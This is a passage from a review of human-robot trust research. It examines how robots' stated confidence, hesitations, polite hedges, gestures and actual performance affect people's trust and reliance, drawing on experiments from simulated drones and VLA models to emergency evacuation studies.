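Accurate reports significantly reduced failures compared with no report. Participants also gave up more often when they had a report, perhaps because an unfavorable one led them to expect a hard task. Under this scoring, giving up is sensible when a task is likely to fail. Trust ratings rose slightly but not significantly. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, trust and performance rose together, but here people made better use of the robot without trusting it noticeably more, so trust ratings alone would have shown almost none of the reports' effect.

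The random labels also had an effect. People steered more by hand after a poor report and less after a good one, and Conlon and colleagues saw that people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. A stated confidence level is easy to act on, so an uninformative one is harmful.

In *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022), participants directed a search and rescue robot through a simulated building after a disaster. The robot scanned each victim and recommended one of four responses, from no action to medical evacuation. This was a Wizard of Oz study, meaning that a hidden person controlled the robot while participants believed it was autonomous. Participants knew that the robot's recommendations were right 70% of the time. In one of two missions, the robot also stated its confidence.

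Average trust on a seven-point scale was slightly higher when participants heard the robot's confidence, at 5.34 against 5.20 in the first mission and 5.14 against 5.09 in the second. The difference was not significant (p = 0.121), although the abstract reports higher trust. Participants' decisions matched 70% to 72% of the recommendations with or without this information. Because this rate was so close to the robot's accuracy, Wolff concludes that reliance was already well calibrated. But that match, like Ana's, does not show whether participants rejected the bad recommendations or some of the good ones.

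The result also doesn't count against stated confidence, because Wolff randomised the confidence figure for each victim. The figures averaged 70% over a mission, in line with the robot's accuracy, but they didn't indicate which recommendations were wrong, so participants had good reason to ignore them.

The form of the message may still have affected people's trust in the robot, even though the confidence number was uninformative. Among those who received confidence information, trust averaged 5.55 when the robot communicated through graphics and 4.82 when it used text. This was one of several unplanned comparisons in a small sample, so the result needs to be replicated.

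### Stating confidence only when it should change a decision

A robot that announces its confidence before every movement will probably annoy people around it, and they may stop listening. Some researchers have therefore tried showing confidence, or a warning, only when a person is about to rely on a machine too much or too little.

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined the road image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints, when the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. A gauge on the screen showed its current reliability throughout.

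The gauge alone did not help much. People who saw only the gauge inspected 15% of the checkpoints themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, not a significant change. They kept trusting a drone that was wrong half the time, even though participants who inspected the images during the storm were right 86% of the time.

The warning system inferred trust from participants' choices, so it could detect overtrust without asking them how they felt. Someone who picks automatic inspection presumably expects the drone to do better than they would. That expectation is wrong if the drone's real success rate is lower than the person's. When a participant made such a mistaken choice at least twice within three checkpoints, the system gave a warning. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

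The written message worked best. People who received it did 17% of their inspections manually in good weather and 63% in the storm. They also became better at telling which roads had potholes. On a standard measure where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.92 in the storm, compared with 0.38 for people who received no warning. Their overall accuracy was 72% against 60%, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. The analysis covered 116 people and left out another 78 who steered the drone off its route and ran out of time.

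The change in behaviour is large, but it may not be a change in trust. The message told people that they had chosen badly and gave no reason. Some may have looked at the gauge again and revised their opinion of the drone, while others may just have done what the message suggested. The method also requires knowing both the robot's success rate and the person's. In the simulation, the researchers set the drone's accuracy and could safely assume that people would outperform it in the storm. A robot on a factory floor would have to estimate both rates.

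In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023), the system predicts what a message will do before showing it. The method, called Pred-RC, estimates how likely a person is to rely on the machine if it shows its confidence, and how likely if it does not. It then compares each estimate with the machine's chance of success:

gap = | probability that the person relies on the machine − probability that the machine succeeds |

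Pred-RC shows the machine's confidence only if doing so would shrink, by a chosen amount, the gap between the machine's chance of success and the predicted probability that the person will rely on it. Raising that amount produces fewer messages. In one case from the experiment, the machine had an 85.4% chance of success. The model predicted a 65.7% probability that the participant would rely on the machine if it showed its confidence, and 34.9% if it did not. Showing it would therefore reduce the gap from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so the machine did, and the participant correctly left the task to it.

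This experiment used a program that read distorted letters, not a robot. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the prediction model on the choices of 151 people and tested the method on 52 others. When the program showed its confidence at random moments, people's choices got worse as the messages became rarer. When Pred-RC chose the moments, their choices stayed about as good with few messages as with many. The predictions sometimes failed. After watching the program make three mistakes in a row, one participant had stopped relying on it, but the model still predicted reliance of about 96%. Pred-RC therefore withheld the message, and the participant did a task by hand that the program would have got right.

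Pred-RC also has a flawed target, because it tries to make the probability of reliance equal to the probability of success. Ana made 32 errors under that policy and would have made 20 by relying on the robot every time. The flaw probably did little harm here, because the program's estimated chances of success were mostly close to 0% or 100%, where matching the probability is nearly the same as always making the better choice.

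A machine's estimated chance of success may not be the most useful number to show people. Fukuchi and Yamada displayed a program's raw confidence score instead, because people in a pilot test relied on the program more appropriately when they saw that score. They suspect this was because the raw scores were spread more evenly between 0% and 100%.

### Does a robot's confidence track its success?

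All these methods require the robot's confidence to be lower when it is about to fail. Wang and colleagues' scout met this condition because the researchers gave it a model of its own sensors, and readings from its other sensors could contradict those from the faulty one.

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, isolated the effect of this condition. They built two image classifiers, programs that label pictures, each right 80% of the time. Both requested a person's help when their confidence was low. One measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even for wrong labels. The other used a separate network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

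In the first of two rounds, people missed an average of 2.4 errors in 50 images with the better-informed classifier and 4.8 with the other. They also stepped in needlessly 4.1 times instead of 9.4. Their trust was about 34% higher, and the team's accuracy was 95% instead of 90%. Since the classifiers were equally accurate, the gains came from the quality of their confidence estimates. The second round gave similar results. However, each round had only eight people, all engineers and scientists at the company that built the system, and labelling pictures is very different from working beside a robot arm.

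Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which, unlike the scout, have no explicit list of sensors and error rates. The simplest way for engineers to derive a confidence figure is from the probabilities the model assigns to its next movement. Zollo and Zemel checked such figures for 22 combinations of model and task set, all in simulation, just before the robot began to move. The accuracy of the figures varied widely. On one set of tasks with everyday objects, OpenVLA succeeded 88% of the time, and its confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 6 percentage points. On a set of longer tasks, it succeeded only 53% of the time, so a worker would have had more need of an accurate figure, but the gap was 38 points. Confidence can also be inaccurate when a robot usually succeeds. Another model, UniVLA, succeeded in 97% of the trials on one set and still had a gap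 of 16 points.

Part of the problem is that the robot's confidence depends on how a person words the instruction. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction and averaged the robot's confidence across them. On one set of tasks, this cut OpenVLA's gap from 8.8 to 5.3 points.

Other researchers have tried to make confidence better at separating failures from successes. Godwin did this by retraining OpenVLA on its own outcomes, but the retraining lowered its success rate. Another option is to leave the robot's model unchanged and train a small detector to identify failures from the model's internal activity. Godwin's best detector scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The retrained model scored higher, but the test was too small to show that it was really better.

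*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) developed the detector approach further. Its method uses successful demonstrations to learn the model's normal internal activity at each stage of a task, and assigns lower confidence when the activity is less familiar. A final step uses recorded successes and failures to convert familiarity into a probability. The method also works with models that generate continuous movements and so don't produce movement probabilities.

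In simulation, Huang and colleagues compared this with a predictor that gave the robot's average success rate every time.

| Source of confidence | Average gap between confidence and success (lower is better) | Ability to separate failures from successes (0.5 is a coin toss) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate every time | 1.7 points | 0.50 |
| VLAConf | 6.2 points | 0.88 |

The constant confidence figure was better calibrated but useless for deciding when to step in, so a buyer who compared robots by calibration error alone would choose the wrong one.

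Huang and colleagues also used the robot's confidence to decide when to hand control briefly to a more expert controller. The robot succeeded in 88.7% of attempts without help, and in 94.7% when it got help in the 10% of attempts that looked riskiest. Help in a random 9% raised success only to 89.7%. When the robot got help in 30% of attempts, success was 92.0%, lower than with help in 10%. The test favoured this approach because the researchers ranked the attempts after recording each one in full, and the helper was another program rather than a person, who might be busy or disagree.

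They then tried the method on a real arm, in 151 attempts at three tasks. The results are much less encouraging when compared with the constant predictor. The scores below are the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The last column shows the score for always stating the arm's actual success rate on that task, which nobody could have known exactly in advance.

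| Task | Successes | VLAConf's score | Score of a constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The arm's confidence scored no better than a constant prediction on any of the three tasks. For towels, always answering "50%" would have scored better. These scores combine calibration with the ability to separate failures from successes, so the confidence may still have contained some warning of failure. But the scores don't show that a worker could have used it to predict which towels the arm would fail to fold.

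## The view that signals sway people more than they inform them

A confidence figure that predicts nothing can do harm because people tend not to ignore it. Conlon and colleagues' participants tended to follow even randomly chosen reports. Sceptics about signals think this is normal. In their view, people respond to a robot's manner much as they would to a person's, whether or not it is related to the robot's chance of being right.

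A signal informs people if it widens the gap between how often they accept the robot's good advice and its bad advice. It merely sways them if it raises or lowers their acceptance of both alike. Both effects can show up as a change in trust or compliance, so telling them apart takes some care.

### An unsure robot that was more convincing

In *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility* (2013), Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues had 38 students read puzzles aloud to a humanoid robot called Lucas through a tablet. In one puzzle, students told Lucas that James strengthens his heart if he does regular aerobic exercise, but that James did not strengthen his heart, and asked what follows. Lucas replied that James had a congenital heart defect, and the students then agreed, disagreed or reported not understanding.

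Half the students saw the robot, Lucas, act confident, with wide eyes, raised eyebrows and opening phrases such as "That's easy." The others saw it act uncertain, with narrowed eyes, a furrowed brow and phrases such as "Hmm, that's a tough one." The explanations and intonation were the same in both versions, so the robot's manner could not help students pick out the better answers. They accepted 75% of the explanations from the uncertain robot and 63% from the confident one.

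In a second experiment with 45 students, Lucas answered half the puzzles with a deduction instead, for example that James did not exercise regularly. Students accepted 87% of these deductions, and the robot's manner made no clear difference. When Lucas gave explanations, students again agreed more often with the uncertain robot.

Khemlani and colleagues suggest that people took the uncertain manner as a sign of deeper thought. Considering several possibilities helps with an explanation, because it goes beyond the given facts, but adds nothing to the deduction, which follows from those facts alone. They predict that uncertainty would also help with harder deductions, which require the reasoner to keep several possibilities in mind.

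The statistical evidence is fragile. The first comparison gave p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which detects a difference in only one direction. Such a test suits a prediction made in advance, but the researchers called the result surprising, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.08. A fuller analysis that allowed for differences among students and puzzles did support the effect (p = 0.04). In the second experiment, the difference between explanations and deductions was barely significant (p = 0.045). Lucas's replies were also recordings, as 45% of the first group and 58% of the second suspected, although the effect remained when the analysis accounted for their suspicion.

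A bigger gap in the design is the lack of a neutral Lucas for comparison. The robot's uncertain manner may have made its explanations more convincing, or calling the puzzles easy may have put people off. The puzzles also had no single right explanation, so the students who agreed more often were not making more mistakes.

### One hesitation, several meanings

Hesitation can also make a robot sound unwilling. Chen and Yao (2025), in *To ‘errr’ is robot*, showed 63 people videos of a humanoid robot answering a person's requests and questions, sometimes fluently and sometimes hesitantly. In a memory test, people were significantly more likely to remember the hesitant answers as refusals. Another 59 people heard the same conversations as exchanges between two humans and showed the same bias. Chen and Yao found no difference in the size of the bias between the two groups, although with groups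 this small they could have missed a modest one.

These results fit with Lucas's if listeners infer the cause of a hesitation. After a request, the likely cause is reluctance. Suppose, for illustration, that people hesitate before 60% of their refusals and 20% of their acceptances. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a hesitation makes a refusal three times as likely as an acceptance. After a hard puzzle, careful thought is a better explanation than reluctance. If careful thinkers say "hmm" 60% of the time and guessers 30% of the time, a "hmm" makes careful thought twice as likely as a guess, again assuming equal odds beforehand.

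In other settings, the listener mainly wants to know whether the robot has heard. According to TechRadar's *Mumbling robots more pleasing than the silent type*, people giving spoken commands tolerated a delay of only about two seconds, but longer delays stopped irritating them when the robot filled the silence with "um" or "well". In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people thought a robot arm was less competent when it paused silently on its way to a handover.

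Each of these inferences makes sense when the speaker is a person. A robot's "um" may come from a slow network connection, which is as likely to delay a good answer as a bad one, and an agreement as a refusal. In that case the ratios of three to one and two to one become one to one, and the listener should conclude nothing from the "um". A worker who asks a robot to hold a panel and hears "um, I can hold it" may go and find a clamp instead, even though the delay was unrelated to whether the robot could hold the panel.

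### Hedges that express tact instead of doubt

People also hedge to be polite. Cristen Torrey watched expert bakers advise less experienced volunteers and identified how they softened their advice, as Laursen reports in *Polite Robot Overlords Will Be More Persuasive*. *How a robot should give advice* (Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler, 2013) then tested two of these techniques with videos of human and robot helpers: hedges such as "probably", and discourse markers, which are small words such as "well" that make speech less abrupt. Either one made the helper more acceptable, but using both worked no better than using one.

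The word "probably" can express politeness instead of doubt, which is a problem for robots that state their confidence in words. An expert baker who says "you probably want to fold that in gently" is certain and is only softening the instruction. A robot that copies this habit will say "probably" even when it is certain. If a robot arm says "this is probably the left bracket" all morning as a polite phrasing, workers have no reason to check the bracket when it says the same thing in the afternoon because its camera has lost focus. A percentage avoids this confusion because people don't use percentages to be polite.

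Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found in *What a Thing to Say!* that when a robot declines a request, people consider direct, formal wording more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal wording. People expected the robot to adjust its politeness, but not to copy human manners strictly. This counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, that people treat a robot's manner exactly as they would a person's.

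### Gestures with no intention behind them

The sceptics' best experiment concerns a different kind of trust, that a partner will share money fairly. Researchers in Boston first paired 86 students who did not know each other. Each pair talked for five minutes, face to face or by text chat, and then played a game. Each player had four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 to the partner if given away. Students who had talked face to face predicted their partner's gift about 37% more accurately, so the partner's manner must have conveyed some information. The researchers traced this to a group of four gestures: touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away. No single gesture predicted much, but people who made more of them gave fewer tokens.

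The second experiment replaced one partner with Nexi, a humanoid robot that two hidden operators controlled. Sixty-four people talked with it for ten minutes. For about half of them, Nexi replaced some of its ordinary gestures with the four gestures, making each one to three times. The operator who supplied its voice did not know which gestures it was making. People who saw the four gestures liked Nexi as much as the others did, but rated it about three quarters of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. People who trusted it less expected fewer tokens from it and offered it fewer.

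Between people, the gestures gave some indication of what a person would give, because the person's intentions affected both. People drew the same inference about Nexi, although it had no intentions about the tokens and the experimenters had assigned its gestures at random. The effect on the tokens was small, though, and fully mediated by the ratings of trustworthiness. The exchange also differs greatly from work at a bench, where a worker has little reason to wonder whether the robot arm is selfish.

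### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues tested whether a manner that can win trust for a robot also protects that trust when the robot's advice turns bad. They published the experiment in *Science Robotics* and summarise it in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (2026). Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" with half of them, and kept still with the others.

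In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three sessions with the robot Pepper. Each session began with four minutes of small talk about a subject such as travel or music. The man then chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. He also ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, wandered off the subject and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

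The researchers measured trust with questionnaires after each session, a count of how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's, saliva tests for the hormone oxytocin, and a forehead sensor that tracked activity in the front of the brain.

Errors lowered trust in both versions of the robot. Pepper's influence score, based on the changed decisions, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. The faulty session always came last, so tiredness or another factor may explain some of the drop, but an expressive manner clearly did not prevent the loss of trust. An older study of a humanoid kitchen assistant suggested the opposite. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) concluded that people are likely to trust an expressive robot more even if it makes mistakes,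 and may even lie to it to spare its feelings.

It is much less certain that expressiveness made Pepper's errors more damaging. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says people lost trust in the expressive version faster and more steeply. The researchers' article, despite its headline, reports that errors reduced trust and influence with both versions, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. With the expressive robot only, two brain regions involved in noticing broken norms and working out other people's intentions became more active and more closely coordinated. Closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. Drexel University calls these analyses exploratory, meaning they suggest a hypothesis for another experiment to test. These correlations among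 25 men are weak evidence that each step caused the next.

The researchers interpreted the oxytocin as a sign of vigilance, although it is better known for its role in bonding. It rose during errors in both groups, but was associated with lower trust only when the robot was expressive. By contrast, the University of Zurich reported in August 2026 that oxytocin increased trust in men who were not very trusting to begin with.

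The brain activity isn't simply a sign of a broken social bond either, because the pattern changed with the setting in *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026), a dissertation by the lead researcher. When people worked with a robot on goal-directed mental tasks, activity at the front of the brain was higher with the robot that performed well. Topoglu suggests that people concentrate on the task in one setting and look out for errors in the other.

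The motionless Pepper is the closer comparison for people who work beside a robot arm. The men seemed to treat its errors as glitches, and how much they trusted it did not predict whether they took its advice. If that holds for arms without faces, a robot's social manner matters less at a workbench than these experiments with humanoids suggest. The experiment also can't show whether either version made people's judgement more accurate, because a preference among five paintings has no right answer.

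### An apology without a repair

People's trust in a robot can recover even if its performance doesn't improve. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students built a wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. The robot fetched bricks in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. It succeeded once and failed once in each task. When it succeeded, it showed a happy face and gave a short confirmation. After it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

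| Average trust (0 to 100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and the glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the lost trust regained | 44% | 38% |

Much of the recovery was in how warm the robot seemed. In the fetching task, ratings of warmth and communication went back up to the high 70s, while ratings of competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Even that smaller rise is hard to justify, because an apology is no evidence that the robot will bring the right brick next time. The students may have been polite to a sad-looking robot, and the questionnaire could not distinguish politeness from a change of mind.

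It is also unclear how much the apology helped restore trust, because Naderi and colleagues had no condition without one. Some of the trust might have returned anyway as the annoyance wore off. The five students with the least favourable attitudes to robots trusted the robot less after the first apology. Several of them said that on a noisy building site, with time short, they would rather the robot act immediately than express regret. Across the whole group, 90% would have given the robot another chance after one failure, but only 63% after two.

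### Tying a persuasive cue to performance

One reply to the sceptics is that a cue can help people only if it affects them. If people trust a robot less when it looks unsure, an engineer can make it look unsure when it is likely to fail. In nearly all these experiments, the researchers fixed the robot's manner in advance, so people could not benefit from it. Conlon and colleagues found that random labels swayed people and that accurate labels reduced failures, and people may well have followed both for the same reason.

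The reply works only if the cue pushes people in the right direction. If a robot gave 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and people accepted them at the rates from the first experiment with Lucas, they would accept 63% when the robot seemed confident and 75% when it seemed uncertain. Real workers would behave differently, but the example shows why the direction matters.

| Robot's manner | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
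|---|---|---|---|
| Always confident | 12.6 | 29.6 | 42.2 |
| Always uncertain | 15.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Confident when right, uncertain when wrong | 15.0 | 29.6 | 44.6 |
| Uncertain when right, confident when wrong | 12.6 | 20.0 | 32.6 |

The robot that shows its doubts honestly does worst, because people accept more of its bad advice when hesitation makes it look thoughtful and less of its good advice when confidence makes it look glib. The always uncertain robot does better than the always confident one only because most of the advice is good. If only 20 of the 100 recommendations were right, the uncertain robot would lead to 65 errors and the confident one to 57.8.

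The size of the effect also matters. Even in the last row, where the manner matches the outcome perfectly and works in people's favour, there are more errors than the 20 a person would make by accepting everything, because a shift of 12 percentage points is too small to help much. Okamura and Yamada's written warning about the drone had a far larger effect. It gave no reasons, so it arguably swayed people more than it informed them, but it came at the right time.

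Designers therefore have to test how strongly, and in which direction, a cue sways people in a given task before they connect it to the robot's confidence. People might also learn to discount a misleading cue as they see its results, but few of these experiments allowed for that. Lucas's students never found out whether an explanation was correct, and Nexi's partners met the robot only once.

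## The view that performance outweighs anything a robot signals

People who share a workbench with a robot see its results, often hundreds of times a week. Some researchers expect those results to determine how much people trust the robot, whatever it signals.

Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose one worker sees a robot arm move smoothly and expects it to succeed at 90% of its tasks, while another sees the same arm hesitate and expects 60%. Suppose also that each first impression carries as much weight as watching 10 tasks. Both workers then see the arm succeed at 80 of 100 tasks. The first worker's estimate becomes (9 + 80) / 110, or 81%, and the second's becomes (6 + 80) / 110, or 78%. The gap between their estimates shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 3.

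Soldiers' experience fits this view. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a combat robot system called SWORD, which reached Iraq in 2007 in working order. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to work safely. A bomb disposal unit, by contrast, thought so highly of its robot that the unit gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. Errors by the robot Pepper also lowered people's trust, whether it was expressive or motionless.

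The arithmetic applies only to overall trust, however, and does not help either worker predict which task the arm will fail next.

### What the meta-analyses compared

Hancock and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into average effects. They found 29 studies of trust in robots from 1996 to 2010. Ten reported usable correlations, and 11 reported usable comparisons between experimental groups. They sorted the influences on trust into those of the person, the environment and the robot. They divided the robot's influences into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality, closeness and humanlike appearance.

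| Influence | Correlation with trust (studies) | Effect in experiments, in standard deviations (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Performance correlates with trust far more strongly than the other factors do, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust. The results of the five studies behind that figure also varied far more than chance would explain. Performance has a much smaller lead in the experiments, which are better evidence of cause. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental figure for performance may be unstable because it comes from two studies.

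The analysis also includes little evidence about signals. The researchers searched for studies with terms such as "failure rate", "anthropomorphism" and "robot personality", but none of their terms referred to a robot's confidence, hesitation or explanations. One of the papers they included is about robots that revealed their intentions through seemingly unintentional behaviour, and another is about communication style, but none has a title about stated confidence. The analysis therefore suggests that reliability matters more than a friendly appearance, but not whether it matters more than an accurate warning. Nearly all the studies measured trust by asking people once, after the interaction, so the results don't show whether people relied on the robot at the right moments.

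A later paper, *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction*, suggests that research should focus on improving performance when people are unsure how reliable a robot will be. Only one of its two statistical models gave a significant result. A valid signal also has most to add when people are unsure of a robot's reliability, because they have no track record to go by.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with the scout robot varied both performance and signals, so it allows a more direct comparison of their effects. Among people who heard only the robot's verdicts, trust was 2.08 points higher with the perfect robot than with the faulty one. Adding confidence messages to the faulty robot raised trust by 1.84 points, nearly as much. People had seen the robot assess only 24 buildings by then, and its performance might have affected their trust more after a month. But the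 result is hard to reconcile with the claim that signals make little difference.

### Better decisions without more trust

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) tested how confidence signals and changes in reliability affect people who share control of a robot. Operators guided the robot along a course and could switch between steering by hand and letting it drive itself. Its reliability dropped at different points in the run.

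According to slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, 12 operators received no information about the robot's confidence and 16 others saw an indicator of it. The operators also had secondary tasks, and their pay depended on those tasks, time, collisions and wrong turns.

Early drops in reliability lowered trust during the run, but questionnaires at the end missed much of the loss. This partly supports the performance view, since failures did lower trust. But trust was also slow to change, so an operator's trust could be out of date when they made a decision.

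The indicator made no difference to trust. It improved operators' choices between manual and automatic control, but also increased their workload and made them switch between them more often.

These results support the view that performance outweighs signals in shaping trust, but they undercut that view for reliance. Ana and Ben from the earlier example could give the arm the same trust rating, and a signal could help Ana choose tasks as well as Ben does without changing her rating. Conlon and colleagues' accurate confidence reports had a similar effect.

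The evidence for both halves of that conclusion is weak. A simple comparison between groups of 12 and 16 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations or larger, which is more than any average effect that Hancock and colleagues found. The experiment may therefore have missed a useful change in trust caused by the indicator. The operators without the indicator were also older, with a mean age of 37, compared with 22 for those with it. Younger operators might have switched modes more often, or chosen better, for reasons unrelated to the robot's confidence.

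The extra workload can cancel the benefit. With the arm that pauses before 20 of its 100 tasks, a worker who heeds every pause avoids 10 errors but has to take over 20 times. The signal is worth having only when an error is worse than the effort of two takeovers.

Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing. That would mean fewer interruptions, but the robot has to detect its own failures. If it misses one, it will give no warning, and workers who have learned to wait for a warning will assume that the robot is working properly.

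An earlier experiment further complicates the view that performance matters most. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, found that drops in reliability affected operators' trust, as well as when and how often they switched modes. But in a regression analysis of many possible influences, trust was more closely tied to operators' own actions than to the robot's performance, even though they had watched the robot fail. The analysis doesn't show which caused which. Operators who trusted the robot less may have acted differently, or those who steered badly may have blamed the robot.

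### Leaving a robot that fails

Desai's operators could take control from the robot, but someone following a guide robot can only follow it or leave. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments on this choice, with 106 and 129 people. Each person had to find the exit of a simulated office building twice, and chose before each attempt whether to use a guide robot.

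A good robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A poor one either took a roundabout route lasting about 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In the first experiment, people expected a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the second, they had to imagine an emergency they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds.

The table covers the 90 people in each experiment who used the robot the first time.

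| Second attempt | Bonus, good robot | Bonus, poor robot | Emergency, good robot | Emergency, poor robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the robot again | 83% | 70% | 97% | 50% |
| Said they had trusted it | 80% | 40% | 90% | 35% |

After one failure, the robot lost the trust of about half the people who had followed it. Whether it had wandered or stopped in the wrong place made no significant difference. This strongly supports the view that performance drives trust. However, people gave their trust ratings after the second attempt, in which a poorly performing robot failed again, so their memory of how they had felt beforehand may reflect both failures.

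Participants were more likely to follow a robot they said they did not trust when only money was at stake. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, an earlier report on the same experiments, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) found that 26% of participants in the bonus experiment followed the robot the second time despite saying they did not trust it, compared with 12% in the emergency experiment. Some gave curiosity as their reason, and others thought even a poor robot was better than none.

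Participants were told that about half of people survived without a robot and that people with a bad robot typically did not. Anyone who expected the robot to fail again should therefore have gone alone, but half the people with a poor robot followed it again. If people's trust in a robot starts high, it can fall and still be too high.

Performance can affect trust only if people notice it. In pilot tests, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except near the exit. Others watched a robot repeatedly drive into a wall and did not understand that it had failed. Robinette and colleagues had to drop these failures from the experiments because participants took too long to recognise them, or never did. The experiments therefore included only failures that people could see, which makes people look more responsive to performance than they would be to the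 full range of robot errors.

### Following a robot into a smoke-filled hallway

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) got a very different result when they staged the emergency physically. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, a robot guided 26 people one at a time, and half of them saw it perform poorly. When the researchers simulated a fire minutes later, all 26 followed the robot.

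In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. The robot led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit with red lights, its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was marked with exit signs.

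Chance does not plausibly explain the difference from the online emergency. Online, half of people abandoned a robot that had performed poorly. If the same rate applied here, the probability that all 13 people who had just seen the robot perform poorly would follow it is about 1 in 8,000.

The researchers also tried worse failures on smaller groups, which brought the total to 42 people. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. For several volunteers, the robot had stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter had said it was broken. The robot pointed another group of six towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. According to Gizmodo, two squeezed past a couch to get in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency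 exit.

This appears to refute the performance view. People had watched the robot fail minutes earlier, yet the failure made no visible difference to what they did. The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Its label, lights and pointing arms all signalled competence, but none depended on whether it could find the way out. If those signals outweighed the failure, the experiment supports the sceptics who think signals sway people.

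Other explanations are less damaging. The robot had failed to find a meeting room efficiently, but people may have thought that a machine built for emergencies would have a separate, tested evacuation plan. Gizmodo adds that they might have assumed the familiar exit was close to the fire. The volunteers had also agreed to follow this robot at the start of the study, and nobody asked them to reconsider. Online, by contrast, people got an explicit choice before each attempt, and the robot had just failed at the same task.

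The robot's performance during the emergency did affect trust. Georgia Tech reports that people questioned its directions when it made obvious errors at that stage, and all six people it sent towards the dark room said afterwards they would not trust it again. A fairer conclusion is that people did not apply the lesson of one failure to a new and more urgent task. The experiment cannot show whether the smoke, the change of task or the lack of an explicit choice was responsible, because all three differed from the online version.

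Similar conditions could arise in a factory. A worker who has seen a robot arm fetch the wrong bracket all morning may still accept whatever it holds out when the production line is about to stop.

### Failures that look competent

Robinette and colleagues found that the type of failure did not matter, but both of their poorly performing robots failed because they could not find the way. A robot arm can fail in more ways. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three: slips, in which the robot executes a sound plan badly; lapses, in which it loses the plan partway through; and mistakes, in which the plan is wrong.

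The 326 participants watched online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The rating counted as positive if they bet on the robot and negative if they bet on the coin, which gave a score from −5 to 5. The table shows how much the average score changed after the first video.

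| What the arm did | Failure only | Failure, then success in the same video |
|---|---|---|
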